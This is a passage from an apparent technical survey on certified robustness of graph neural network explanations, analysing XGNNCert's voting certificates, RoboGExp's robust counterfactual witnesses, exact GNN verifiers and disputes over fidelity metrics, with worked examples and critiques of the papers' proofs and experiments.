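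This assumes that the outsider still has 7 votes when more changes are allowed. An attacker can add one new edge with each change, so the pool of outsiders grows with $M$. Suppose several missing edges have 13 votes each, because the explainer scored them highly as filler. With two changes, only two of them can enter the graph, and the third-strongest outsider still has 7 votes. With three changes, the third-strongest outsider has 13 votes, and the gap falls from 13 to 7. Three changes can close only six votes of this gap, but a fourth could reverse it. The certificate is then three changes instead of six.

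In general, the certified perturbation size is

$$M^* = \min\left(\left\lfloor \frac{n_y - n_b + t_y - 1}{2} \right\rfloor,\; M_h\right)$$

where $n_y$ and $n_b$ are the votes for the winning label and the runner-up, and $t_y$ is 1 if the winner also wins ties and 0 otherwise. $M_h$ is the largest $M$ for which

$$v_l - v_{h_M} + t_l > 2M$$

Here $v_l$ is the number of votes for the original edge ranked $\lambda$-th, and $v_{h_M}$ is the number for the outsider ranked $(k-\lambda+1)$-th when $M$ new edges may join the outsiders. The term $t_l$ is 1 if the original edge wins a tie between the two.

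With the default settings, an edge appears in about 22 subgraphs, including its own and about 21 that use it as filler. Even if an edge received all 22 votes and its rival none, its lead would survive only ten or eleven changes, whereas a unanimous label would survive at least 34. The explanation therefore usually withstands fewer changes than the label. Using more groups raises both limits.

The explanation may tolerate more changes than the certificate guarantees. A change closes the gap by two only if it affects a subgraph that contains both edges and currently votes for the explanatory edge but not its rival. Two given edges share only about seven of the 70 subgraphs. If four of those meet the condition, closing the gap of 13 takes nine changes instead of seven. The paper leaves open whether its formula gives the best possible number.

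### Results

On SG+House, a set of 1,000 artificial graphs in which the house motif is the ground truth, XGNNCert guaranteed at least two of five explanatory edges under an average of 6.2 arbitrary changes. That is a lot for graphs with about 16 edges, but the certificate for a particular graph can be much lower than the average. The paper's list of datasets gives six explanatory edges rather than five, and a house has six edges. If six is correct, the guarantee covers a third of the explanation.

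The table shows explanation accuracy, the fraction of marked edges that are in the ground truth, with PGExplainer as the explainer. The values for random edges follow from the average size of the graphs and their ground truth, assuming the two molecule datasets count each bond twice. The last column gives the share of the explanation's edges that changed when the attack by Li and colleagues altered two edges outside the explanation.

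| Dataset | PGExplainer alone | With voting | Voting without filler | Random edges | Changed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | 0.740 | 0.725 | 0.053 | 0.39 | 7.4% |
| Diamond | 0.745 | 0.729 | 0.045 | 0.36 | 0.0% |
| Wheel | 0.629 | 0.571 | 0.042 | 0.57 | 4.2% |
| Benzene rings | 0.552 | 0.468 | 0.102 | 0.27 | 1.4% |
| Fluoride and carbonyl groups | 0.531 | 0.373 | 0.096 | 0.22 | 1.4% |

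The paper concludes that XGNNCert maintains the accuracy of the original explainers. This is roughly true for House and Diamond, but voting reduced PGExplainer's accuracy by 15 per cent on benzene rings and by 30 per cent on fluoride and carbonyl groups. The paper also tested GSAT and another explainer, ReFine, and tried four values of $T$ from 30 to 90. Even with the best $T$ for each combination of explainer and dataset, voting was less accurate than the original explainer in 12 of 15. On Wheel, voting with PGExplainer was no more accurate than picking random edges would be on a graph of average size. Graphs that contain the wheel may be larger than average, though, in which case random edges would be less accurate.

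Without filler, accuracy is near zero, far below that of random edges, probably because of how XGNNCert breaks ties. No edge can have more than one vote without filler, so many edges tie, and XGNNCert picks the lowest-numbered ones. If the nodes of the motif have high numbers, the chosen edges will nearly always lie outside it. The near-zero accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the subgraphs contain no useful information. The certified perturbation size of zero without filler is a firmer result because it follows from the formula.

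Under attack, XGNNCert was far more stable than V-InfoR. Two changes can alter at most two of the 70 subgraphs, so they can shift the votes for any edge by at most two. However, the comparison does not include PGExplainer without voting, which would show how much the voting contributes. The attack also exploits the loss of a single explainer. An attack designed to exploit close votes might do more damage, though never more than the certificate allows.

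### How much the votes depend on the graph's edges

The default settings raise a more basic doubt about what XGNNCert certifies. An average graph in SG+House has about 14 nodes and 16 edges. Dividing 16 edges among 70 groups leaves about 56 groups empty. The subgraph for an empty group contains only filler, about 27 node pairs that don't depend on the graph's edges. About four fifths of the subgraphs therefore contain no information about which nodes the graph connects.

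The votes for edges have the same problem. Of the roughly 22 subgraphs in which an edge appears, only about five include any edges because the graph has them. In the other 17, the edge's score depends on the nodes' features and on which pairs the hash function grouped. The graph's own edges mainly determine which pairs are eligible for the explanation. Such votes are bound to be stable, but they are weak evidence of why the GNN gave this graph its label.

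The results for labels support this interpretation. Without filler, at least 54 of the 70 subgraphs of an average SG+House graph have no edges at all. These subgraphs are identical, so they all vote for the same label and decide the outcome. The vote was still correct for 90.0 per cent of graphs, compared with 90.5 per cent with filler and 92.0 per cent for an ordinary GNN, so the nodes alone must be nearly enough to predict the label.

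Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a good test for such cases in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*. A neural network that ignores edges is "infinitely robust" to edge changes, so a certificate is worth having only if its certified accuracy is higher than that network's accuracy. On SG+House, a network that ignores edges should be correct for about 90 per cent of graphs under any number of edge changes. XGNNCert reaches 90.5 per cent with no changes, so its guarantee for the label can add almost nothing there. The consequence is worse for the explanation, because if a model hardly uses edges, an explanation made of edges can be perfectly stable without describing how the model works.

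Using fewer groups would put more of the graph into each subgraph. But even with 30 groups, more than half would be empty for a graph of this size, and the explanation could tolerate at most about five changes. Larger graphs would fill the groups better, but the filler would also grow because the number of node pairs increases with the square of the number of nodes.

### What the guarantee leaves out

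XGNNCert cannot directly certify the explanations of a GNN that is already in use. The certificate applies to the vote, which is a different model from the original GNN and sometimes gives a different label. The GNN also needs retraining, because the subgraphs are very different from ordinary graphs. For a molecule of 21 atoms, a subgraph contains about 60 arbitrary filler bonds and usually no real ones. With 30 groups, a GNN trained only on the original graphs mislabeled between 35 and 65 per cent of the subgraphs. In *Robust Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Graph Curvatures*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object to retraining as a route to robust explanations because it produces a different model, whose explanations can mislead people about the original one.

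The guarantee also doesn't identify which edges will remain in the explanation. A chemist may learn that at least two of five marked bonds would remain after six changes, but they could be any two. If the rest of the explanation changes, the chemist might reach a different conclusion about the molecule.

The theorem also does not guarantee that the surviving edges are correct, because it only compares the new explanation with the old one. The paper describes the surviving edges as ground-truth edges, which follows only if the old explanation was entirely right. If four of the old explanation's six edges were correct and two were wrong, a guarantee that two edges survive would hold even if only the two wrong ones survived.

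The definition covers any attack, but the paper assumes that attackers never delete explanatory edges, because a user could easily notice this. That is reasonable for an attacker who wants to stay hidden, but less so for data errors, which can remove an important edge as easily as any other. If $\lambda = k$, deleting a single explanatory edge makes the guaranteed result impossible.

#### Node numbers

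The hash function uses node numbers, which have no meaning in a molecule. Two databases may list the same atoms in a different order, and XGNNCert could then give the same molecule two different explanations, each with its own certificate. Across the five random orders tested in the paper, explanation accuracy averaged 0.466 on benzene rings (standard deviation 0.007) and 0.358 on fluoride and carbonyl groups (standard deviation 0.037). These averages are fairly stable, but they don't show whether individual molecules kept the same explanation. Measuring the overlap between each molecule's explanations under different orders would show this.

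Gosch and colleagues avoid the problem by hashing the features of an edge's two end nodes. This would work less well for molecules, because if the features describe only the type of atom, all bonds between two carbon atoms would end up in the same group.

#### The choice of explainer

The proof assumes that an unaltered subgraph always produces the same votes. An explainer with a random start breaks this assumption because its votes on an unaltered subgraph can change between runs. The tests therefore excluded GNNExplainer and used three explainers that give stable results. In five runs of GNNExplainer on the same graphs, an average of 37 per cent of the explanatory edges differed between two runs on House and 77 per cent on fluoride and carbonyl groups. Fixing the random start for each subgraph would satisfy the proof, but the certificate would hold only for that start, and another start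 could give a different explanation even with no edges changed.

#### Cost

XGNNCert runs the explainer once for each subgraph, so 70 groups take about 70 times as much computation, although the runs can be parallel. Memory is a harder limit for large graphs. A network of 10,000 nodes has about 50 million pairs of nodes, so each subgraph would contain about 15 million pairs as filler, and all 70 would contain about a billion. The datasets in the tests average between 10 and 21 nodes per graph.

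### Certificates since XGNNCert

XGNNCert seems to have no direct successor. In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues still described it as the first certificate for explanations of GNNs and noted that it covers only tasks on whole graphs. The XGNNCert paper discusses an extension to node classification but leaves it for future work. The extension is difficult because every subgraph would have to contain the target node and enough of its neighbourhood for a meaningful vote, while each edge change would still have to affect only a few subgraphs. Social and product networks, where GNNs usually label individual nodes, therefore lack such a certificate. *Generating Robust Counterfactual Witnesses for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) instead looks for subgraphs that remain valid explanations when other parts of the graph change.

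Later research on certificates for labels has exposed a weakness of voting on sparse graphs. Gosch and colleagues study poisoning, in which an attacker alters the graph used for training. They train a separate GNN on each group of edges and have the GNNs vote. With more than 50 groups on the citation network Cora-ML, nodes have almost no neighbours left, and the GNNs do no better than a network that ignores edges. An earlier method, PGNNCert from *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025), did worse than such a network on every dataset in their comparison, and they call its certificates against edge changes vacuous.

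Their remedy also uses filler, but the filler is more informative. A first GNN, trained on a single group, predicts the class of each node, and the method then adds edges between nodes that probably belong to the same class. Since the filler for a group depends only on that group's own edges, a changed edge still alters only one vote. On both Cora-ML and PubMed, using 800 groups, this raised accuracy above that of the network that ignores edges. A similar method might give XGNNCert's subgraphs more information about the input graph, but it would rely on connected nodes usually having the same class. That is common in citation networks but may not hold for bonded atoms in a molecule.

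Other work checks an existing GNN instead of replacing it with a vote. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) determines exactly whether any permitted change to edges or features can alter a prediction. *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (September 2026) applies another form of verification to models of power grids, with uncertain values for nodes and for the lines between them. Both methods certify only the GNN's output. An exact check of GNNExplainer would have to cover hundreds of rounds of optimisation as well as the GNN.

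## Subgraphs proved to remain explanations when other edges change

XGNNCert guarantees that its explanation of an altered graph will still include some of the edges from the original explanation. Another kind of guarantee is a proof that a given subgraph still explains the prediction after other edges change. A chemist could then use the same subgraph to explain the prediction for a family of similar molecules. An explainer run on one of those molecules might still return a different subgraph, because a prediction can have several valid explanations.

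Qiu, Wang and colleagues, in *Generating Robust Counterfactual Witnesses for Graph Neural Networks*, define subgraphs that remain explanations for node classification when other edges change. They assume the GNN has fixed weights and always gives the same output for the same input.

### From plain witnesses to robust ones

Let $M(v, G)$ be the label that the GNN gives node $v$ in graph $G$, and call this label $l$. A subgraph $G_w$ can explain the label in three increasingly strict senses:

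- A **factual witness** yields the label on its own, so $M(v, G_w) = l$.
- A **counterfactual witness** is a factual witness whose removal changes the label, so $M(v, G \setminus G_w) \neq l$. Removal deletes the witness's edges but keeps all nodes.
- A **$k$-robust counterfactual witness** remains a counterfactual witness in every graph $\tilde{G}$ that differs from $G$ by at most $k$ added or deleted edges, all of them outside the witness.

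The witness itself never changes, so it always yields the label on its own. A proof of robustness therefore has to establish two other conditions for every permitted $\tilde{G}$:

$$M(v, \tilde{G}) = l \quad \text{and} \quad M(v, \tilde{G} \setminus G_w) \neq l$$

Suppose a GNN labels an account $v$ malicious when its neighbours' scores add up to more than 0. Its neighbours $p$, $q$ and $n$ score 3, 2 and −4, so the sum is 1 and $v$ is malicious. The link $v$–$p$ is a counterfactual witness because it gives 3 on its own and removing it leaves −2. It is not 1-robust, because deleting $v$–$q$ lowers the sum to −1 and changes the label. The links $v$–$p$ and $v$–$q$ together are 1-robust. The only other link is $v$–$n$, and deleting it raises the sum to 5, so $v$ stays malicious. Removing the witness as well leaves a sum of 0, which is not malicious.

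Qiu and colleagues motivate their definition with a molecule whose nitro group is a counterfactual witness for "mutagenic". In a similar molecule that lacks two bonds, the counterfactual explanation is an aldehyde, a carbon atom bonded to an oxygen and a hydrogen. Someone who saw only the first explanation would not learn about the aldehyde. The robust witness extends from the nitro group to the aldehyde's carbon atom and is meant to explain the label of both molecules.

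A counterfactual witness also has to include alternative reasons for the same label. In a second example, a GNN labels a file vulnerable because of two attack paths, either of which is enough. Each path alone is a factual witness, but only the two together are counterfactual. Including both paths makes the explanation larger, but it avoids the near-ties that make other explainers switch between equally good reasons.

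### How hard witnesses are to check and find

Checking a plain counterfactual witness takes only two runs of the GNN, one on the witness and one on the rest of the graph. The check runs in time polynomial in the size of the graph.

Checking robustness is harder because the number of altered graphs grows quickly with $k$. Qiu and colleagues show that it is NP-hard by relating it to link building, the NP-hard problem of choosing $k$ new links to a web page that raise its PageRank most. PageRank is the share of time that a random walker spends at a node. Some GNNs use PageRank to weight the evidence from other nodes, so finding the most damaging $k$ changes for such a GNN is at least as hard as link building. More precisely, the check is in co-NP, since a single damaging change is enough to prove that a witness is not robust.

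Qiu and colleagues also state that finding a robust witness is co-NP-hard in general. The search may well be hard, but their proof sketch has gaps and does not prove it. They consider the opposite question, whether a graph has no robust witness at all. Their procedure guesses one subgraph and one change that breaks it, which proves only that this subgraph fails. They then infer that the search is hard because checking a given subgraph is hard. That doesn't follow either, since some solutions can be easy to find even when arbitrary candidates are hard to check.

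### The tractable case: networks based on PageRank

APPNP is a GNN design that first scores each class from a node's own features and then averages these scores over the graph with PageRank weights. Let $H_{u,c}$ be node $u$'s own score for class $c$. Let $\pi_G(v)_u$ be the share of time that a random walk spends at $u$ if it keeps restarting at $v$. The lead of label $l$ over class $c$ is then

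$$m_{l,c}(v) = \sum_u \pi_G(v)_u \left(H_{u,l} - H_{u,c}\right)$$

The worst-case margin is the smallest value of this lead over all permitted graphs. If it is positive for every other class, no permitted change can alter the label.

In *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019) compute this margin exactly for the case where each node has its own limit $b$ on how many of its outgoing links may change. They divide the links into fixed ones and "fragile" ones, which an attacker may add or delete. The attacker is rewarded each time the random walk visits a node that favours the rival class.

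1. Start with any set of changes.
2. Compute the value $x_i$ of each node $i$, which is the reward that a walk starting there can expect.
3. For each fragile link from $i$ to $j$, compare $x_j$ with the average value of $i$'s current neighbours. Adding the link helps the attacker if $x_j$ is above that average, and deleting it helps if $x_j$ is below.
4. At each node, choose the $b$ changes that help most. Repeat from step 2 until the choice no longer changes.

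This greedy procedure finds the best attack because improving the choice at one node never lowers the value of another node. In tests with 10,000 fragile links, it finished in a few rounds and a few seconds. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) extends it to attacks in which adding a link and deleting one are weighted differently.

The result does not extend to a limit on the total number of changes, which Bojchevski and Günnemann show makes the problem NP-hard again. In that case they compute only a lower bound on the margin. The case that Qiu and colleagues claim takes polynomial time has both a limit $b$ per node and a total limit $k$, so their claim does not follow from the earlier result.

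In practice, their algorithm searches for the most damaging set of changes without limiting its size, then rejects the witness if that set has more than $k$ changes. They acknowledge that this can reject valid witnesses. Some of these rejections are easy to avoid, because if the larger set leaves the label unchanged, no set of $k$ changes can alter it. The result is unclear only when the larger set changes the label.

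### When the label survives but the explanation does not

The polynomial-time check depends on Lemma 4 of Qiu and colleagues, which states that a counterfactual witness for an APPNP is $k$-robust exactly when the most damaging changes leave the label intact. This covers the first of the two conditions above. For the second, Qiu and colleagues wrongly conclude that because removing the witness changes the label in the original graph, it must do so in every altered graph.

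A three-node graph shows this. Suppose $v$ is linked to $p$ and $n$, there are two classes, and the walk restarts with probability one half at each step. The nodes' own leads for label $l$ are 1 at $v$, 10 at $p$ and −10 at $n$. The proposed witness is $v$–$p$.

| Graph | Lead of label $l$ at $v$ |
|---|---|
| Original graph | 0.67 |
| Witness alone | 4.00 |
| Original graph without the witness | −2.67 |
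| After adding $p$–$n$ | 0.60 |
| After deleting $v$–$n$ | 4.00 |
| After deleting $v$–$n$ and removing the witness | positive |

The first three rows show that $v$–$p$ is a counterfactual witness. The next two rows cover every possible change to one edge outside the witness, and $v$ keeps its label in both. Lemma 4 would therefore certify the witness as 1-robust. But with $v$–$n$ removed, $v$ keeps its label even without the witness, because its own features favour that label.

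The molecule with the nitro group and the aldehyde has the same problem if the two deleted bonds lie outside the nitro group. Both versions of the molecule are mutagenic, so the label doesn't change. But the nitro group is no longer counterfactual, because the aldehyde is now enough for the label. If we checked only the label, we would count the nitro group as robust, although the example is meant to show that it is not.

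If there are two classes and the only limit on changes is per node, a second search could supply the missing check. It would start from the graph without the witness and look for the permitted changes that most favour $l$. If $l$ still scores lower than the other class, the witness is counterfactual in every permitted graph. With more classes, it would be enough to show that one particular class always scores higher than $l$. Some valid witnesses would fail this test, because different classes may score higher than $l$ after different changes.

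### How RoboGExp builds a witness

Qiu and colleagues propose an algorithm, RoboGExp, that finds witnesses by alternately expanding a subgraph and checking it. In the example of the malicious account, with one permitted deletion, it would proceed roughly as follows.

1. Start with the node $v$ and no edges.
2. Look for the most damaging deletion. Deleting $v$–$p$ lowers the sum from 1 to −2, while deleting $v$–$q$ lowers it only to −1. Add $v$–$p$ to the witness.
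3. Look again outside the witness. Deleting $v$–$q$ still changes the label, so add this link too.
4. Check the result. The only remaining deletion, $v$–$n$, does not change the label, and the two links pass.

To explain several nodes, RoboGExp handles them one after another and grows a single witness for all of them. In the molecule example, it starts with the three bonds around one atom and considers two ways to expand the witness for a second atom. The expansion that reaches the aldehyde's carbon atom passes the check, while the other fails because it doesn't connect to any mutagenic structure.

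Expansion moves the dangerous edges into the witness, where the definition assumes nothing changes, but it doesn't make the prediction more robust. If a database error removes $v$–$p$, the guarantee no longer applies. The larger the witness, the fewer changes the guarantee has to cover, so a value of $k$ means little without the size of the witness.

Expanding the witness also cannot protect against added edges, because a subgraph cannot contain an edge that does not exist yet. Suppose the account $v$ gains a link to a new neighbour with a score of 5. The sum is now 6 with the witness and 1 without it, so $v$ is classified as malicious either way and the witness is no longer counterfactual. In a social network where anyone can add links to suspicious accounts, there may be no robust counterfactual witness.

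If the check fails, RoboGExp returns the whole graph, which is useless as an explanation. A smaller witness may still exist, since the published pseudocode stops after the first failed check. The whole graph isn't always robust either, because edges can still be added. In the path a–b–c from the first section, adding a–c makes node a positive even without the two original edges, so the whole path is not a 1-robust counterfactual witness. Qiu and colleagues regard the whole graph as robust because nothing remains outside it to change, but this is true only of deletions.

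### Experiments with RoboGExp

Qiu and colleagues tested RoboGExp on artificial graphs with planted house-shaped subgraphs, a protein network, the citation network CiteSeer and a Reddit network with about 115 million edges. They compared it with CF² and with CF-GNNExp, which looks for a small set of edge deletions that changes the label. The table shows the results for 20 CiteSeer nodes and up to 20 edge changes, most of them deletions.

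| | RoboGExp | CF² | CF-GNNExp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between old and new explanation | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Loss of the label when the explanation is removed (ideal: 1) | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Loss of the label when only the explanation is kept (ideal: 0) | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Size (nodes and edges) | 66 | 132 | 78 |

The distance is the number of edits that turn one explanation into the other, divided by the size of the larger one. RoboGExp's explanations changed less than half as much as those of the other two methods, and it kept its advantage as the number of edge changes varied from 4 to 20. Comparing the explanations' sizes is less fair, because RoboGExp builds one explanation for all 20 nodes, while the other two methods explain each node separately and then combine the results.

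The distance also doesn't test the guarantee directly, because it compares the original explanation with a new one that RoboGExp generates on the altered graph. If the original is a robust witness and the changes lie outside it, the user can keep it. Checking how often the original subgraph was still a counterfactual witness would have tested the guarantee more directly.

Not all the explanations in these tests were valid witnesses. A score of 0.79 for removal means between 10 and 21 per cent of the nodes failed the counterfactual test. Qiu and colleagues attribute these failures to nodes that changed their label and had no robust witness apart from trivial ones. A user can detect them by running the GNN twice, so RoboGExp could have flagged the explanations that failed.

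The guarantee is doubtful even for explanations that pass this simple test. The experiments used a three-layer graph convolutional network instead of an APPNP, so the polynomial-time check does not apply. The general check requires trying every permitted combination of changes. With 60 edges outside the witness, there are about four quadrillion ways to delete exactly 20 of them. The results are therefore evidence that RoboGExp is a good heuristic, but not that it proved robustness to 20 changes.

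RoboGExp was also faster than the other methods, taking 59 per cent as long as CF-GNNExp and 12 per cent as long as CF² in one comparison. A parallel version divides the graph among several processors and combines their results in a final check. On Reddit, increasing the threads from two to ten made the parallel version about 3.4 times as fast, compared with five times under perfect scaling.

In the first of two case studies, on a molecule with an aldehyde, RoboGExp gave one explanation that also held for two variants with one bond missing, while CF² gave a different explanation for each variant. In the second, the label of a paper on quantum computing changes from "Physics" to "Computer Science" after new citations. This case doesn't illustrate robustness, because the label changes. "Physics" is also not among the six classes that the RoboGExp paper lists for CiteSeer.

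### Exact verification for other GNNs

Newer verifiers could extend such proofs beyond APPNP. GNNev, from Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, translates the GNN and the permitted edge changes into constraints and uses a solver to check whether any combination of changes alters the label. It starts with the GNN's last layer and adds earlier ones only if the result is still undecided. It supports GNNs that combine neighbours by their sum, maximum or mean. With up to two edge deletions and three-layer, sum-based GNNs, it finished every node of Cora within 40 seconds and every node of CiteSeer within two minutes.

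*Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (Lu, Tan and Benedikt, 2025) replaces the general solver with a faster search called Roblight. Roblight treats every fragile edge as unknown and computes upper and lower bounds on the GNN's scores. If the bounds are inconclusive, it picks one edge and examines the cases with and without it separately. With four layers, sum aggregation and up to ten deletions, Roblight solved 10,826 of 10,832 tasks on Cora in an average of 0.2 seconds. GNNev solved 8,122, averaging 23 seconds on those it finished. However, GNNev's approach can produce a certificate that someone else can check, while Roblight's cannot.

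Roblight's results also suggest how large some witnesses must be. For 580 of Cora's 2,708 nodes (21 per cent), deleting a single edge could change the label, so a robust witness for such a node must include every edge with this effect. Another 1,447 nodes (53 per cent) kept their label no matter how many edges were missing.

Both tools let the user choose the fragile edges, so the user could hold the witness fixed by leaving its edges out of that set. This would check the first condition exactly. To check the second, the user would remove the witness, keep its edges absent, and test whether any permitted change restores the label. Roblight's general search can handle this test, but its bounds would need adapting. GNNev would need a different final constraint. Neither paper tries this, though it looks feasible for a few deletions in a citation network.

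Added edges are harder to handle, because a graph has far more possible edges than existing ones. Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska say that the size of the fragile set limits their method in practice. Lu, Tan and Benedikt show that the problem is NP-complete even for a fixed GNN, so no exact method can solve every case in polynomial time unless P equals NP. *Formal Verification of Graph Convolutional Networks with Uncertain Node Features* (2024) instead computes a region that contains all possible outputs, in time polynomial in the number of uncertain edges. This method covers the kind of GNN used in the RoboGExp experiments, but the result can be inconclusive if the region includes more than one label.

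### Proofs that only require the label to survive

A guarantee is easier to obtain without the counterfactual condition. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) applies prime implicant explanations, an idea from formal logic, to graphs. Such an explanation is a subgraph that keeps the label the same no matter which of the graph's other edges are deleted, and no smaller part of it does so. For the malicious account, $v$–$p$ and $v$–$q$ together form a prime implicant. The link $v$–$p$ alone does not, because the label changes when $v$–$q$ is deleted and $v$–$n$ is kept. The definition allows any number of deletions but doesn't cover added edges.

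*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) describes a standard way to find minimal explanations of this kind for neural networks in general. The method starts with the whole input, tries leaving out one feature at a time, and uses a verifier to check whether the remaining features still guarantee the prediction. Applied to edges instead of features, it would need 31 verifier calls for a molecule with 31 bonds. It would also address the problem of finding minimal explanations, which Qiu and colleagues leave for future work.

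The method works because adding edges to a sufficient explanation never makes it insufficient, since fewer edges remain that could change. Adding an edge to a counterfactual witness, however, can invalidate it. The counterfactual test removes all the witness's edges and checks whether the label changes, so if the added edge was evidence against the label, removing it may bring the label back. In the three-node example, $v$–$p$ is a counterfactual witness, but $v$–$p$ and $v$–$n$ together are not. A search that shrinks or grows a witness one edge at a time can therefore miss a valid one.

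Most current explanation tools still don't check whether a subgraph remains an explanation when other edges change. For example, the verification step in *Declarative Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (demonstration, October 2026) tests the factual and counterfactual conditions only on the given graph.

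## Whether a changed explanation is a wrong explanation

*Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* concludes from its attack that users cannot trust explanations of GNNs. This argument assumes that a small change that preserves the prediction also preserves the model's reasons for it, and that each prediction has only one correct explanation. If both assumptions are true, an explanation that changes must be wrong either before or after the change.

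The first premise, which the paper presents as a hypothesis, is sometimes false. In the path a–b–c, adding the edge a–c keeps node a positive but gives the GNN new and stronger evidence for the label, so a faithful explainer should mark the new edge. GXAttack shifted the predicted probabilities by 0.09 to 0.16 on average, which suggests that it also often changed what the model based its predictions on.

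The second premise fails whenever more than one part of the graph is enough for the prediction, as in the molecule with two nearly tied motifs. This can happen even on benchmarks that are supposed to have one correct explanation. On graphs with planted house motifs, *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found that either the square or the triangle inside the house, on its own, leads to the correct prediction about as reliably as the whole house. So an explainer that marks the square on one graph and the triangle on the next may be right both times.

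An incomplete explanation can still mislead a user who takes it to be complete, but this depends on what the user thinks the explanation claims. If the square and the triangle are each enough for the prediction, an explanation that shows only one of them is true when read as "these edges are enough for the prediction" and false when read as "the GNN needs these edges". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues more generally that one cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful without deciding what it claims about the model.

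### Telling the three cases apart

A changed explanation can therefore mean that the explainer made an error, that the GNN now relies on other edges, or that both explanations are correct but incomplete. In principle, removing edges and rerunning the GNN can distinguish these cases. The table shows the expected results for a clear example of each, assuming the old explanation was correct for the original graph.

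| | Remove old edges from original graph | Remove old edges from altered graph | Keep only new edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer error | Label changes | Label changes | Label changes |
| GNN relies on other edges | Label changes | Label stays | Label stays |
| Both correct but incomplete | Label stays | Label stays | Label stays |

Removing the old edges is more informative than keeping only those edges. Without the path a–b–c, node a loses its label in the original graph but keeps it once the edge a–c has been added. Keeping only the old edges would not reveal that the GNN has switched to other edges, because that test discards the rest of the graph and so gives the same result whichever graph the edges came from.

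Real cases can be mixtures, for example if the GNN shifts slightly and the explainer amplifies the shift. The attack studies measured how many edges changed or how well the explanation matched a planted motif, and neither measurement is enough to tell the three cases apart.

### Why ground truth cannot settle the question

Comparing both explanations with a known motif tests only whether they match what determines the label in the data, though it seems easier than removing edges. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises several problems that Faber and colleagues found with such comparisons. For example, a GNN that must tell graphs with motif A from graphs with motif B can learn to detect only B and answer "A" by default. A faithful explainer then cannot mark motif A, because the GNN never uses it. Conversely, a trivial method that marks the nearest neighbours may match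 the motif without reflecting anything about the GNN.

Agarwal and colleagues designed ShapeGGen to avoid these problems, but results on its graphs still raise doubts. *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* found no notable difference in explanation accuracy between nodes that the GNN classified correctly and nodes that it misclassified. Accuracy even tended to be lower for the most confident predictions. If matching the motif meant identifying what the GNN used, one would expect a worse match for misclassified nodes, unless the GNN had used the motif and still predicted the wrong label.

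### Fidelity and unfamiliar graphs

Fidelity tests an explanation against the GNN itself, as the dispute requires, but it does so by running the GNN on graphs unlike those it was trained on. *Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations for Graph Neural Networks via Robustness Analysis* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a GNN labels a molecule mutagenic because of its NH₂ group, but an explainer wrongly marks a harmless bond between carbon and chlorine. The fidelity test then runs the GNN on this bond alone. The GNN learned from whole molecules, so its output for such a fragment means little, but the output happens to be "mutagenic" again and the wrong explanation passes the test.

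A correct explanation can fail in the same way. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, note that the NO₂ group in MUTAG has only two edges, far fewer than a whole molecule. *GInX-Eval* (2023) also warns about such reduced graphs. The same problem arises when the explanation is removed instead of kept. In that case, Tai and colleagues consider it particularly severe for self-explaining models, whose training never includes the part of the graph outside the explanation.

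Fidelity also favours large explanations. The full graph is a perfectly faithful explanation of itself, as *BAGEL* (2022) notes, but it is useless. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* combines the two tests by their harmonic mean and proves that a correct, minimal explanation can score zero, the worst possible score. For example, if either of two nitro groups is enough for the label, removing one leaves the label unchanged. That group alone therefore scores 0 on the removal test, which makes the harmonic mean 0 too.

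Some researchers therefore now make weaker claims about fidelity. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) uses it only to compare explainers under the same procedure.

### Removing fewer edges

Zheng and colleagues keep the test graphs closer to real ones by removing fewer edges. In the removal test, they delete each explanatory edge with probability 0.1. In the other test, they keep the whole explanation and delete each edge outside it with probability 0.1. They average the results over 50 random draws.

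To check this measure, they dropped correct edges from ground-truth explanations and added wrong ones, then tested whether fidelity ranked the damaged explanations by their distance from the ground truth. For a graph convolutional network on MUTAG, the rank correlation for the removal test was −0.19 with full removal and −1.00 with the milder version, where −1 is ideal. For the test that keeps the explanation, the correlation improved from −0.28 to 1.00, where 1 is ideal.

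These results are impressive but narrow. Zheng and colleagues calculated the correlations separately for each proportion of wrong edges, so the results show that the measure detects missing correct edges, but not whether it detects extra wrong ones. The measure also failed on one of the eight combinations of dataset and GNN, GIN on Tree-Grid, where both the old and the new version ranked the explanations almost exactly backwards. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this is because GIN generalises poorly on this task.

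Milder changes have another drawback when a prediction has several reasons. Suppose a GNN predicts "mutagenic" if both bonds of at least one nitro group are present, and each bond outside the explanation survives with a probability of 0.9. If a molecule has one such group and the explanation misses it, the label changes in 19 per cent of draws. If the molecule has two groups and the explanation misses both, the label changes only when each group loses a bond, which happens in 3.6 per cent of draws. With a correct explanation, the label never changes. The difference between a correct and an irrelevant explanation is therefore small in the cases where explanations are most likely to switch between reasons.

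### OAR: giving less weight to unnatural graphs

Fang and colleagues' measure, OAR, also keeps the explanation fixed and varies the rest of the graph. It then gives less weight to altered graphs that look unnatural.

1. Train a variational autoencoder, the kind of model that V-InfoR uses, on the dataset. It reconstructs edges badly for graphs unlike those in the dataset.
2. Hold the explanation fixed and randomly change edges elsewhere to make many altered graphs.
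3. Run the GNN on each altered graph and record the probability of the original label.
4. Average these probabilities, weighting each by the inverse of the autoencoder's error. The closer the average is to the original probability, the better the explanation.

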